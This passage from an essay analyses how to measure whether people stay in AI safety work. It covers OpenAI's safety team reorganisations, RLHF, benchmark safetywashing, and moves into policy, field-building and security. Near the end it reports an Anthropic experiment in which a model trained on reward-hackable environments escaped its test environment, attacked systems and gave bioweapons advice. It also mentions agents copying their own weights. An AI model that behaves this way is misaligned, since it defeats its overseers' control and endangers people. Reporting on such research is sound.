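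On the employer test, Epoch probably falls outside the field, because its stated purpose was to understand AI rather than make it safer. The role test probably also excludes someone whose job there was to forecast progress. The content test is harder to apply. A government can use a forecast of when AI could automate scientific research to judge how long it has to prepare, and an investor can use the same forecast to decide where to put money. Neither use is part of the forecaster's daily work, so most of that work addresses a severe risk only indirectly. An Epoch researcher who studied how an AI system might escape control would have a better claim to be doing safety work than one who estimated next year's spending on chips.

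Epoch's staff differ in their motives. According to *You Better Mechanize*, Jaime Sevilla, another of Epoch's founders, cares about safety but worries mainly about concentration of power, and has substantial reasons for wanting AI to develop faster. A colleague could have taken the same job because she feared extinction. A survey would need to ask each of them why they took the job, and would need answers given before April 2025, while no one yet had a reason to defend or disown the founders of Mechanize.

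A coder could reasonably treat Epoch's forecasting as borderline and some of its individual projects as clearly inside the field. The same standard should apply to Larsen's forecasting at the AI Futures Project. If his job there counts because better forecasts help people prepare for dangerous AI, then comparable forecasting at Epoch counts too, and three people left AI safety when Mechanize was founded. If only work that addresses a risk directly counts, nobody left the field when Mechanize was founded, but Larsen may not have returned to it when he took up forecasting.

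Whether or not Epoch counts as a safety organization, its three founders went from publishing research about AI progress to building tools that speed it up. A retention study that left Epoch off its list of safety organizations would not record their moves as exits. It would show the change only if it separately counted people entering capabilities work.

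## Can people stop doing safety work without changing jobs?

A safety researcher at a frontier lab can move away from safety work without anyone outside noticing, whereas the founders of Mechanize announced their move and reporters wrote about it. The lab may dissolve her team and move her to another, or her tasks may drift toward product work while her title stays the same. Or she may continue the research she joined to do and find that it speeds up model development by making models more useful. A survey that records only employer and job title could count her as retained in every case.

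### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company then had. Its first leaders were Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. According to unnamed sources in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), Sutskever played no role in directing the team after Thanksgiving 2023. Both men resigned in May 2024. Kahn reported that OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

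Little is known about where they went. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its research teams. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, citing Wired, named John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, as the new head of research on the risks of more powerful models. Schulman left OpenAI within about three months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. That could be 3 people or 20, and nobody seems to have published a list.

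Kokotajlo also estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work. By late August 2024, about 16 of them remained. Kahn's 25 may not all be among those 30, but if they were, at least 9 of them had left OpenAI within about three months of the reassignment.

The Mission Alignment team was smaller and lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had transferred its seven employees to other teams and that Joshua Achiam, who led it, would become the company's "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) put the number at six or seven and noted that OpenAI had not revealed their new teams. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*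 (吕, 2026) reported that OpenAI maintained they were still doing similar alignment work. If that is right, all of them stayed in safety work, but outsiders cannot check this.

It is also unclear whether all seven were doing safety work. Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Panda describes it as keeping the company's models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Explaining the mission to colleagues might not count as safety work under a content test, though testing models would.

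Achiam's own case is also hard to classify. As chief futurist, he planned to study what could go wrong as AI changes society, which might well count as safety work. But 吕 calls the post nominal and reports that it gave Achiam no power to review products before launch. In July 2026, Achiam announced that he would leave OpenAI at the end of the month and said that he could pursue the same mission outside a frontier lab, so he may have stayed in the field after leaving.

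OpenAI has reorganized other safety teams. In October 2024 it broke up its AGI Readiness team, and Fortune (2024) reported that the staff would join other teams. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team, which assesses whether its models pose catastrophic risks, and had divided the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI told ETV Bharat that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement who all report to the head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

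Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI did not dispute the arrangement itself, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. The disagreement is largely about whether to call the result a team. Under a role test, a coder who believed the newspaper would have to reassess every member, while one who believed the company would still count them all as safety workers. A content test would give the same result either way, because the people would be doing the same work.

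The clearest public example of someone changing fields inside OpenAI is Aleksander Mądry, who set up the Preparedness team and ran it until July 2024. NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that OpenAI had removed him from that post and given him a job focused on AI reasoning. The company told staff that he would have a bigger role in its research organization, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Fundamental research on reasoning mainly makes models more capable, so the move looks like a transfer to capabilities, although a fuller account of his duties could change that judgment. The move made the news because he was an executive. If a junior researcher made the same move, there might be no public record of it beyond an updated profile, and possibly none at all.

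Leike did the reverse. He left OpenAI and now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, according to Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Anyone measuring the safety field by departures from OpenAI would wrongly count Leike as gone and Mądry as retained.

Kokotajlo's estimate has the same problem. If 16 of 30 people remained, OpenAI had kept 53% of them as employees, but the share still doing safety work could be much higher or lower. If 10 of the 14 who left took safety jobs elsewhere and 4 of the 16 who stayed moved to product work, 22 of the 30 (73%) would still be doing safety work. If all 14 instead quit the field and 10 of the 16 moved to product work, only 6 (20%) would be.

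People also disagree about whether dissolving a team reduces the amount of safety work. Google and Meta have also dispersed safety or responsibility teams, and Axios reports that all these companies defend the practice by saying safety work should happen throughout the company. Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to get resources and a say in decisions. A safety worker who sits with the people building a model can catch problems earlier, which supports the companies' view, but she also takes instructions from a manager whose main job is to ship the model.

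Having a dedicated team doesn't guarantee resources either. Half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Under a role test, its members would have counted as safety workers throughout, even while they lacked the chips for their more ambitious experiments.

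### Task drift

Task drift is a gradual change in what someone does under the same title. Unlike a reorganization, it doesn't happen on a particular date, and nobody appears to have measured how common it is in AI safety.

Suppose a researcher on a safety team spends 90% of her week testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon. She spends the rest reducing needless refusals, where the model declines a harmless request and annoys a customer. The product team asks for more work on refusals. A year later, weapons testing takes 60% of her time, and a year after that, 40%. If the content test requires most of her working time to go to severe risks, she leaves the field in the second year, even though she gave up more safety work in the first year (30 percentage points) than in the second (20).

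The threshold can also hide a large loss across a group. If ten full-time safety researchers each come to spend 30% of their time on product work, all ten still pass the test. Retention is 100%, but the field has lost three full-time equivalents of safety work. Reporting each person's share of time along with the verdict would reveal the loss. People can also drift into safety work, and a survey limited to safety teams would miss a product engineer who gradually takes over a lab's weapons tests.

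Safety work may drift toward products at a company that releases models often. After Leike resigned, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, described an approach to safety that Kahn summarizes as emphasizing tests of models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reports that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. Such testing is safety work under most definitions. But a researcher who came to study the control of superhuman systems, and now checks each release for offensive language, has moved away from severe risks. Under the definition used in this count, she has stopped doing AI safety work, though a broader definition would still include her.

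This sort of drift is more likely because the skills transfer easily. Goldman notes that some of the most effective methods for stopping today's models from writing malware or giving bioweapons instructions came from people who were working on AGI safety.

Publication records are a poor way to tell whether someone has stopped doing safety work. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what could be published. A researcher whose safety papers stop in 2024 may have changed subjects, or she may still be doing safety work but be unable to publish it. The most direct way to find out is to ask her how she divided her time between tasks over the last month. She might hesitate to answer under her own name. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared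 losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both, so a survey of lab staff would probably need to promise anonymity too.

### Was human-feedback training safety work?

Someone can also speed up AI by succeeding at safety research. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A model that has only been through pretraining continues text. If a user types a question, it may answer, or it may write three more questions, because either could come next in a document. RLHF changes this in four steps:

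1. People write good answers to a range of requests, and developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people pick the ones they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.
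4. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behavior discourages strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

The method is appealing for safety because people can often recognize good behavior, even though nobody can write a formula for it. If raters consistently prefer answers that decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model learns to decline. The method is weakest where raters can't judge the answers. A rater who misses an error may reward a confident mistake, which would be a serious problem with systems that know much more than their raters.

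The same four steps also turn a text predictor into an assistant that customers want to use. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, put the critics' case to Kidd in January 2026. He said that RLHF began as a safety technique but turned out to do more for usefulness, and that it helped set off the rush of people and money into AI. Kidd began his reply by saying that "all safety work is capabilities work".

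He explained this with an airplane. People often say that capabilities research makes the engine faster and safety research steers. But once passengers could trust the plane to land where they wanted, they were willing to board, which gave everyone a reason to build a faster engine. Better steering therefore led to more speed, even though the people who improved the steering didn't work on the engine.

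Kidd doubts that researchers can avoid this effect. He argued that theory alone does not seem to be enough to make AI safe, so they have to experiment on real models. To keep the results from helping anyone build stronger systems, they would need a secret lab with enormous resources and a perfectly loyal staff. He also thinks market pressure makes AGI very hard to stop. In his view, a safe system will lose out to a dangerous one unless it performs well enough for people to choose it, so safety depends partly on making models useful.

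He was less sure about RLHF itself, answering "50-50" when asked, in effect, whether it had advanced capabilities needlessly. He said the idea was already circulating and someone else would soon have developed it if Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and their colleagues had not. He added that the safety field was so small before ChatGPT that another year or two would have produced little extra research. The attention that followed helped the field grow, and larger models made new experiments possible, such as having two models debate a question so that a weaker judge can decide it.

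If someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, its inventors deserve less blame for speeding up AI, but also less credit for whatever it did for safety. The point about a small field is stronger, though it covers only the research that existing safety researchers would have done in the extra time. Governments would also have had that time, as would anyone who wanted to build up the field before the race began. Kidd considered that last possibility and thought the early field lacked direction. His job at MATS gives him some stake in the answer, but an even split is hardly a defense of RLHF.

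A retention study has to classify the people who worked on RLHF, but it doesn't have to settle whether RLHF was good for the world. A person's classification can change over time even when the technique does not. A researcher might have trained reward models in 2019 to learn whether human judgments could steer a system that nobody knew how to instruct. She passes a content test that lists alignment. If she still trains reward models in 2026, but to make a chatbot's tone more popular with subscribers, she no longer passes. Her method, employer and title could all be the same, so a coder for the study who saw only "RLHF" on her profile would have no reason to record an exit.

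### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (2024) tested the overlap between safety and capabilities using benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers score their models. It compared dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with those capabilities and with the amount of computation used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

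Suppose five models, ordered from least to most capable, score 40, 52, 61, 70 and 83 on a test of truthfulness. Their capability and truthfulness rankings match exactly, so the rank correlation is 1, the maximum. The developer of a sixth, more capable model could expect a higher truthfulness score without doing any safety research. Now suppose the same five models score 60, 45, 70, 50 and 58 on a test of whether they resist attempts to trick them. The rank correlation is about −0.1, so the developer would have no reason to expect a more capable model to score higher. Work that raises this second score is easier to recognize as a contribution separate from general capability gains.

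A correlation between two benchmark scores doesn't establish what any particular researcher contributed. She might find a method that makes a model more truthful without changing its knowledge, even though truthfulness and knowledge usually rise together. Her work could also contribute to capabilities indirectly despite a low correlation. A technique like RLHF can make a model much easier to sell without making it know more, and benchmark scores don't measure the investment that follows. The models in the study are also at least two years old, and the correlations may be different for current ones.

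*Safetywashing* proposes defining AI safety research as a set of goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capabilities. A retention study that used this definition would have to exclude some people on safety teams, because the scores they work to improve would rise with the next larger model anyway. That seems harsh on a researcher who chose her benchmark before anyone had checked whether it tracked general capabilities, but it does identify work that a lab would get done without her.

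The proposal also assumes that some safety goals can be separated from capabilities. This claim and Kidd's are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Kidd is describing how customers and investors respond to a more usable product after the research succeeds. *Safetywashing* is about whether safety scores correlate with capabilities scores. A method could raise safety scores without raising capabilities scores at all and still bring in money for a larger model.

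### If all safety work is capabilities work, can anyone leave?

Someone could use Kidd's statement to argue that a retention study should not record an exit when a researcher moves from a safety team to pretraining, because both jobs are capabilities work.

The argument uses "is capabilities work" in two senses. It can mean that the work has some effect on the pace of AI, or that speeding up AI is its main result. Kidd's reasons support the first meaning, but the conclusion depends on the second, because a transfer to capabilities is a move into work that *mainly* advances capabilities.

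Suppose a safety researcher contributes 10 units of safety and 2 units of AI speedup a year, and would contribute 1 unit of safety and 10 of speedup in a pretraining job. Both jobs are capabilities work in the first sense because both speed up AI. But if she moves, her yearly contribution to safety falls by 9 units and her contribution to speedup rises by 8. A study that ignored the move because both jobs speed up AI would miss these changes.

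Kidd doesn't draw the skeptical conclusion himself. He said that "some" safety research is perhaps needlessly capabilities-enhancing, which makes sense only if projects differ in how much they advance capabilities. He also described a strategy of using AI to accelerate alignment research more than capabilities research, which would be impossible if the two were the same.

The argument would also mean that nobody counted as working in AI safety at the starting date if any effect on capabilities disqualified a job, so the retention rate would be undefined. If such effects don't disqualify anyone, the study needs another rule to separate the researcher from the pretraining engineer, and the content test already provides one.

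The argument is more persuasive for jobs that are close together. Suppose a safety researcher who trains a model to stop flattering its users joins the product team that tunes its answers. She may use the same data and methods for the same purpose, and customers may like the result just as much. Her old job could have done more to speed up AI than her new one if she worked on a popular assistant before and an obscure feature now. The team names alone are not enough to call this a transfer to capabilities. Without a description of her tasks before and after the move, a coder should put her in the borderline column.

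## Does a move to policy, grantmaking or field-building count as leaving?

A technical safety researcher who takes a job drafting AI legislation has left technical research. Whether she has also left AI safety depends on which group the retention figure covers. In the 2025 field count, 500 of the 1,100 FTEs were in non-technical work. Suppose that each FTE is one person and that, over the next year, 60 of the 600 technical people move into policy, grantmaking and field-building while everyone else stays put. Retention is then 90% in technical research and 100% in AI safety. Under the consistency requirement, the moves can count as exits only if the starting group also excludes the 500 people already in non-technical work.

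A lab that is short of interpretability researchers should care about the 90% figure, but a donor who wants to reduce risk by any route should give more weight to the 100% figure, provided the new jobs are AI safety jobs. Some jobs in policy and philanthropy are not. The verdicts below count a job as AI safety work only if its content is AI safety for most of the person's working time over a year.

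| New job | Still in technical research? | Still in AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk policy | No | Yes |
| General technology policy | No | No |
| Government post that covers AI among other things | No | Only if AI risk takes most of the year |
| Specialist AI safety funder | No | Yes |
| General foundation | No | Only if AI safety grants take most of the year |
| Field-building for AI safety | No | Yes, if the count includes people who support others' safety work |

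### Policy

Larsen's campaign for a licensing authority is easy to classify as AI risk policy. Policy research is harder to classify because it can be several steps away from any decision. For example, an analyst might use a paper comparing two broad types of regulation to criticize a bill, and the bill's drafters might then listen to the analyst. But a theorem about aligning a future system is also several steps away from any model that a company sells, and few people would say that the theorist has left AI safety. A coder who excludes the policy researcher for being too indirect should therefore exclude the theorist too.

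General technology policy covers subjects such as broadband, privacy and competition between online platforms. None of these is a severe risk from AI, so a researcher who moves there has left AI safety work. But the job can reasonably be seen as training for AI governance. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what AI safety employers need. For governance jobs, the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how policy gets made, and people mostly learn this by working in government. The interviews included fewer governance organizations than technical ones, so this finding comes from a small sample.

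If it is right, someone who spends two years working on broadband in a congressional office and then returns to AI risk may be much more useful than if she had gone straight to a think tank. Until she returns, though, a coder applying the content test should record an exit, as they would for someone who takes a capabilities job to learn engineering. The coder can note that she plans to come back.

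Government posts that include some AI work are hard to classify at a single date. Suppose an official spends 80% of her time on AI risk for three months, while the legislature debates a bill, and 20% for the rest of the year. A survey would count her as in during the debate and out six months later. Her average for the year is 35%, so she is out under the test, and a count of FTEs should include 0.35 for her. Neither result measures her influence. If she wrote the clause requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, those three months may have mattered more than years of research.

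### Grantmaking

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work, according to 80,000 Hours. It also funds other causes, so an employer test would not count its AI grantmakers as working in AI safety, but a role or content test would. These grantmakers are few. Asya Bergal (2026), who works there, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that her team of 11 makes up a third of the organization's AI grantmaking capacity and gave away over $150 million in 2025, more than $13 million per person.

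If the other AI teams are staffed in proportion, Coefficient Giving has about 33 AI grantmakers. A researcher who joins them increases that group by about 3% and reduces the 600 technical FTEs in the field count by less than 0.2%. This suggests that one person's move into grantmaking could matter more than a headcount implies. The move still may not be worthwhile, because a 34th grantmaker might mostly approve projects her colleagues would have approved a month later.

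Max Nadeau, for example, interned at Redwood Research, a technical AI safety nonprofit, and now works on technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving. He no longer does the experiments himself, so he would drop out of a count of technical researchers that had included him as an intern. But his job still requires him to judge which experiments are worth doing, so it would be odd to say that he had left AI safety.

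A program officer at a general foundation might spend most of the year on schools and hospitals and make one grant for AI safety. A coder should classify her by her working time and ignore the size of the grant, because a $20 million grant to an established research group may take a week to assess, while twenty small grants to unknown researchers could take most of the year.

When Bergal joined her employer in 2021, she split her time equally between grants for technical safety and grants for capacity-building, its term for field-building. She later switched entirely to capacity-building, partly because she thought that team had several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. She was a grantmaker before and after, so the switch was not an exit from research. It counts as a loss of half an FTE from technical safety if technical grantmaking is included in that field, but as no change for AI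 safety as a whole. Bergal thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking have improved considerably since 2021, so the same switch might gain less today.

### The multiplier argument for field-building

Field-building means recruiting and training people for a field and providing what they need to do their work. In AI safety, this includes running fellowships, teaching courses, organizing conferences and managing shared offices. These tasks reduce risk only through what other people do, so a study should treat field-builders like other support staff. The exception is field-builders whose job requires an understanding of the research, as writing a curriculum or choosing fellows might.

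The usual case for leaving research to do this work is the multiplier argument. Bergal sets out a simple version, which she calls naive:

1. You can spend a little time on direct work, such as research, or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to take it up.
2. If you persuade the friend, she does direct work for the rest of her career.
3. You lose only the little time you spent, so the two of you together do almost twice as much as you would have done alone.

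Bergal points out that the conclusion depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. It also depends on what the friend would have done otherwise. If the friend was about to join the field anyway, you have gained nothing by persuading her. One of Bergal's readers objected that if the friend was doing excellent work in public health, the world loses that work.

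The argument also needs adjusting for someone who gives up research altogether. Suppose a field-builder reaches *n* people in a year and raises each one's chance of joining the field by *p*. Those who join stay for *y* years, and a year of their work is worth *q* times a year of hers. Then:

researcher-years gained per year of field-building = *n* × *p* × *q* × *y*

Suppose a researcher gives up one year of her own research to recruit students into the field. If she reaches 40 students, raises each one's chance of joining by 5 percentage points, and the recruits are half as productive as she is and stay for four years, the gain is 40 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 4 = 4 researcher-years, which is more than the year she gave up. If she raises each student's chance by only 1 point, the gain is 0.8, and she would have done more by staying in research.

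The uncertain number is usually *p*. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has seven staff and has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours assumes, for illustration, that the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join the field, which would make BlueDot responsible for nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per current employee. At 1%, it would be responsible for about 10 careers, or 1.4 per employee. That might still be a good result for five years' work, but it would depend heavily on how good the recruits were and how long they stayed.

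In the simple version, the recruiter spends only a little time on persuasion, so the argument supports recruiting for an afternoon a week more clearly than changing careers. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, holds a similar view. He told Bergal that capacity-building is underrated, but stressed that it goes well with research and that people in direct work should spend more of their time on it. They could follow his advice without leaving research, so a retention study would show no change.

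Bergal goes further. She thinks many "marginal hires" in technical and policy work, at organizations such as Redwood and on Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help shape a capacity-building organization and would do more good that way. A marginal hire is someone an employer only just decides to take on and would lose relatively little without, so the claim doesn't extend to a team's best researcher. Even for marginal hires, Bergal acknowledges that she is sharing her intuitions and has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told her he didn't know how many of these hires could do this, but he thought those who could should strongly consider it.

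Ryan Kidd's career is one of Bergal's examples. Kidd did research in an early MATS program, sent one of its organizers a document on how to improve it, and joined the organizers. He has led MATS with Christian Smith since late 2022. Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He says that Apollo would not exist without MATS. A count limited to technical research would record Kidd as an exit and Hobbhahn as a success, and would not show that the two were connected. Bergal says that her examples are to some extent cherry-picked, so they can illustrate the multiplier but can't show how often it works.

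### What the career-influence surveys measured

The larger body of evidence comes from two surveys that Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023 to evaluate its own grants and to learn how well capacity-building works in general. In each, it asked a few hundred people what had influenced their careers. All of them worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed relatively likely to do so. They included staff at AI labs and at technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, as well as promising people early in their careers.

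The questionnaire asked respondents to name the four most important influences on their current path, with no list to choose from. Answers could be personal, such as "my partner". In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. Of the 329 people in the published breakdown, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named the conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing came next with 11%. Six people, or 2%, named MATS, which had begun less than two years earlier.

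The surveyors found respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organizations, and people found through such an organization are more likely to name one. Respondents also knew that a funder of these programs was asking, which may have brought the programs to mind. Bergal describes both problems and says her team tries to correct for some of them when using the data. She adds that the 2023 results mostly capture effects from 2020 to 2022.

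80,000 Hours cites the same survey as evidence that field-building works, giving the figure as "over 60%", so this is not independent support for Bergal's view. Her team also funds 80,000 Hours, and she commented on a draft of the article.

The surveys are reasonable evidence that many people in the field think these programs changed their careers. They can't show what would have happened otherwise, because someone who joins a university's AI safety group is probably already interested in the subject. They also missed people who attended the same events and then went into finance. If 1,000 students attend a retreat and 30 join the field, all 30 could truthfully call it a major influence even though it had no visible effect on the other 970.

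The survey answers show even less about the value of a researcher who stops doing research. The most common answer was university groups, which students usually run. If students already recruit many good people, a researcher with ten years' experience has little reason to take over the job. To measure the value of such a move, Coefficient Giving would have to compare programs led by former researchers with similar programs led by other people, and then estimate what the researchers would have discovered if they had stayed. It does not appear to have done either.

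### The loss of a mentor

Experienced researchers are scarce, and their departure can cost much more than a headcount shows. The technical organizations that MATS Research interviewed described a major shortage of people who can supervise others. Even with money to hire, each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality suffers. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and talented juniors struggle to get in. (Some large organizations had room for more people but could not hire because of internal limits on staff numbers.)

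Suppose a group has three senior researchers, each supervising four juniors, and one of the seniors leaves to work on AI policy. The group has kept 14 of its 15 staff, or 93%, but it can now properly supervise only 8 juniors instead of 12. Unless it can replace her or promote a junior who is ready, the two remaining seniors must take on more juniors each or the group must shrink to 10 people. If a junior had left instead, retention would also be 93%, but the group could still supervise 12 juniors.

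MATS Research did not ask how much harm such departures do, so this is an inference from the shortage. John Teichman, who conducted all the interviews, presents the report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS trains junior researchers, so it has an interest in the subject, but a shortage of people to supervise its graduates does not especially flatter it.

The shortage also weakens the multiplier argument, because the formula holds only if recruits can find useful work. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organizations, that programs will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, more than three for every technical FTE in the 2025 field count. A researcher who stops supervising to recruit more juniors might add to the number looking for work and leave one fewer person to supervise them.

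*AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of the leaders of MATS, interprets the imbalance differently, concluding that the field needs more founders and training programs. Its author, a founder and field-builder, acknowledges a conflict of interest. Applications to be a fellow are growing 1.8-fold a year and applications to be a mentor 2.2-fold, while the number of people placed in research grows only 1.25-fold. The growth in mentor applications seems to contradict the interviews, but MATS expected to accept only 27% of those applicants for its winter 2026 program, and mentoring a fellow for 12 weeks is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. The two accounts are compatible if the new founders start organizations in which experienced people supervise the recruits, but not if the founders mainly produce more recruits.

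Field-building also has shortages. The think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but 80,000 Hours reports that only a few qualified people applied to help run it. The employers in the MATS interviews also wanted more "Amplifiers", people who coordinate projects between organizations and turn technical work into action, especially in policy. A researcher who is average at experiments but very good at this kind of work could plausibly help more by switching to it.

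Where a senior researcher goes affects how much of her mentoring is lost. If she joins a fellowship program, she may still advise fellows and write the references employers trust most, which come from known researchers who have worked with the candidate. In a legislator's office, she would have little time for either. One critic of the founders essay wanted more researchers to run fellowship programs, arguing that MATS is hard to steer well because almost nobody on its staff is a great researcher or even tries to do that kind of work. If that is right, an experienced researcher could improve a program in ways that someone without research experience could not, though she would probably need to keep doing some research to stay good at judging it.

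She may also find it hard to come back. 80,000 Hours says moving from direct work into field-building is generally easier than the reverse, because running a fellowship leaves fewer visible results to show a research employer. One of Bergal's readers thought capable people exaggerate this danger. He suggested that funders insure against it by promising a monthly stipend for up to five years to anyone who tried field-building, failed and couldn't find another decent job. He expected funders would rarely have to pay for long.

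### Does research produce most of the benefit?

The losses in research would matter less if research were a small part of what the field achieves. Another reader of Bergal's post argued that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes through their research, and that most comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI, how much is at stake and what might reduce the danger. The reader thought building tools to help countries or companies coordinate could also matter a great deal. The reader considered most current alignment research useless, but said the argument did not depend on that.

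If this is correct, a researcher who moves into policy or public communication may give up little and gain a lot. But the claim comes from a discussion thread and isn't backed by measurements. Research is also hard to separate from policy and communication. A legislator may listen to a former researcher because the researcher has seen a model deceive its testers, which depends on someone having run the test. Another participant replied that newcomers who can't contribute to research get fewer chances to advance, because mentors and collaborators gain little from working with them, but accepted that this applies much less to policy and communications.

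A researcher could take about twenty government or company decisions that reduced a risk from AI and ask the people involved what changed their minds. If most cited particular experiments, research would deserve much of the credit, even where a policy adviser had delivered the message. The reader's claim and the case for moving would both look much stronger if most people instead cited conversations that drew on no recent findings.

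## Does a move to security, general machine learning or academia count as leaving?

A safety researcher who moves into security engineering, general machine learning or a university post usually keeps writing code or papers, but her subject may change. Her CV can look similar afterwards, so whoever classifies the move needs specific facts about the new job. The table lists jobs from closest to AI safety work to furthest from it, and classifies each by what takes up most of her working time over a year.

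| New job | Still in AI safety if she mostly... | Out if she mostly... |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations or misuse safeguards at a frontier lab | tests for or blocks severe harms, such as help with bioweapons | measures product quality or blocks spam |
| Information security | protects model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or keeps AI agents contained | protects payment data or office laptops |
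| Reliability or privacy engineering | keeps safety monitors running | keeps a chatbot online or handles requests to delete personal data |
| For-profit safety products | builds tools that customers use against severe risks | builds tools against ordinary business errors |
| Machine learning research on other topics | works on a safety question despite her group's name | works on the group's usual topics |
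| Ordinary software | does safety work elsewhere that takes more time than the job | does the job as advertised |

Safeguards jobs are open to people from outside the field. *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a hiring post, describes the work as solving safety problems and asks for a strong machine learning background but not safety experience. If a safety researcher who takes one of these jobs counts as staying in the field, then an engineer from an advertising company who takes one counts as joining it. Evaluation work is harder to classify, because a lab can use the same test to decide whether a model needs stronger protection or to give its trainers a score to improve. The classification should depend on who receives the results and what they do with them.

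The case for counting information security as safety work is that anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, treats AI security as a category of technical safety work. It reports that nearly half of the AI lab jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills. MATS also includes security work in its figure of 80% for alumni who graduated before 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats this figure as the share who went on to work on AI safety, without mentioning security, so readers who don't count security as safety work will think the figure is narrower than it is.

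The case against counting security as AI safety work is that much of a lab's security work is the same as a bank's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in late 2026 that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei thought the number was representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If a bank would find as many, fixing them is hard to call AI safety work. But any one of those flaws at a lab might offer a route to the model weights, and the engineer who fixes it may never know. It seems reasonable to count work that directly protects weights or contains agents as safety work, and to treat general bug-fixing as borderline.

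Quality control can also be safety work. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models train) for about a month while their owners tested and repaired them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task.

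To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models misbehaved as much. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its repairs mattered, and the dangerous actions were all simulated, but the result is decent evidence that closing these loopholes addresses a severe risk. But repairing a broken task also makes it more useful for training a stronger model, so a coder would need to know which repairs the engineer spent time on.

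A safety start-up's customers may have little interest in severe risks. One alumnus told MATS in 2024 that they were "Co-founding for-profit AI safety company with a product". Suppose the product is a monitor that reads an AI agent's actions and blocks any that the agent's instructions forbid. A lab could use it to catch an agent copying its own weights, and a retailer could use the same program to stop a chatbot offering discounts. If nearly all the customers are retailers and the engineers spend their time on stopping discounts, the engineers have left AI safety work under a content test, even if the company still describes itself as a safety company. MATS reports that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni co-founded active safety or security start-ups, so what these companies sell is worth checking.

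### The 150 Anthropic engineers

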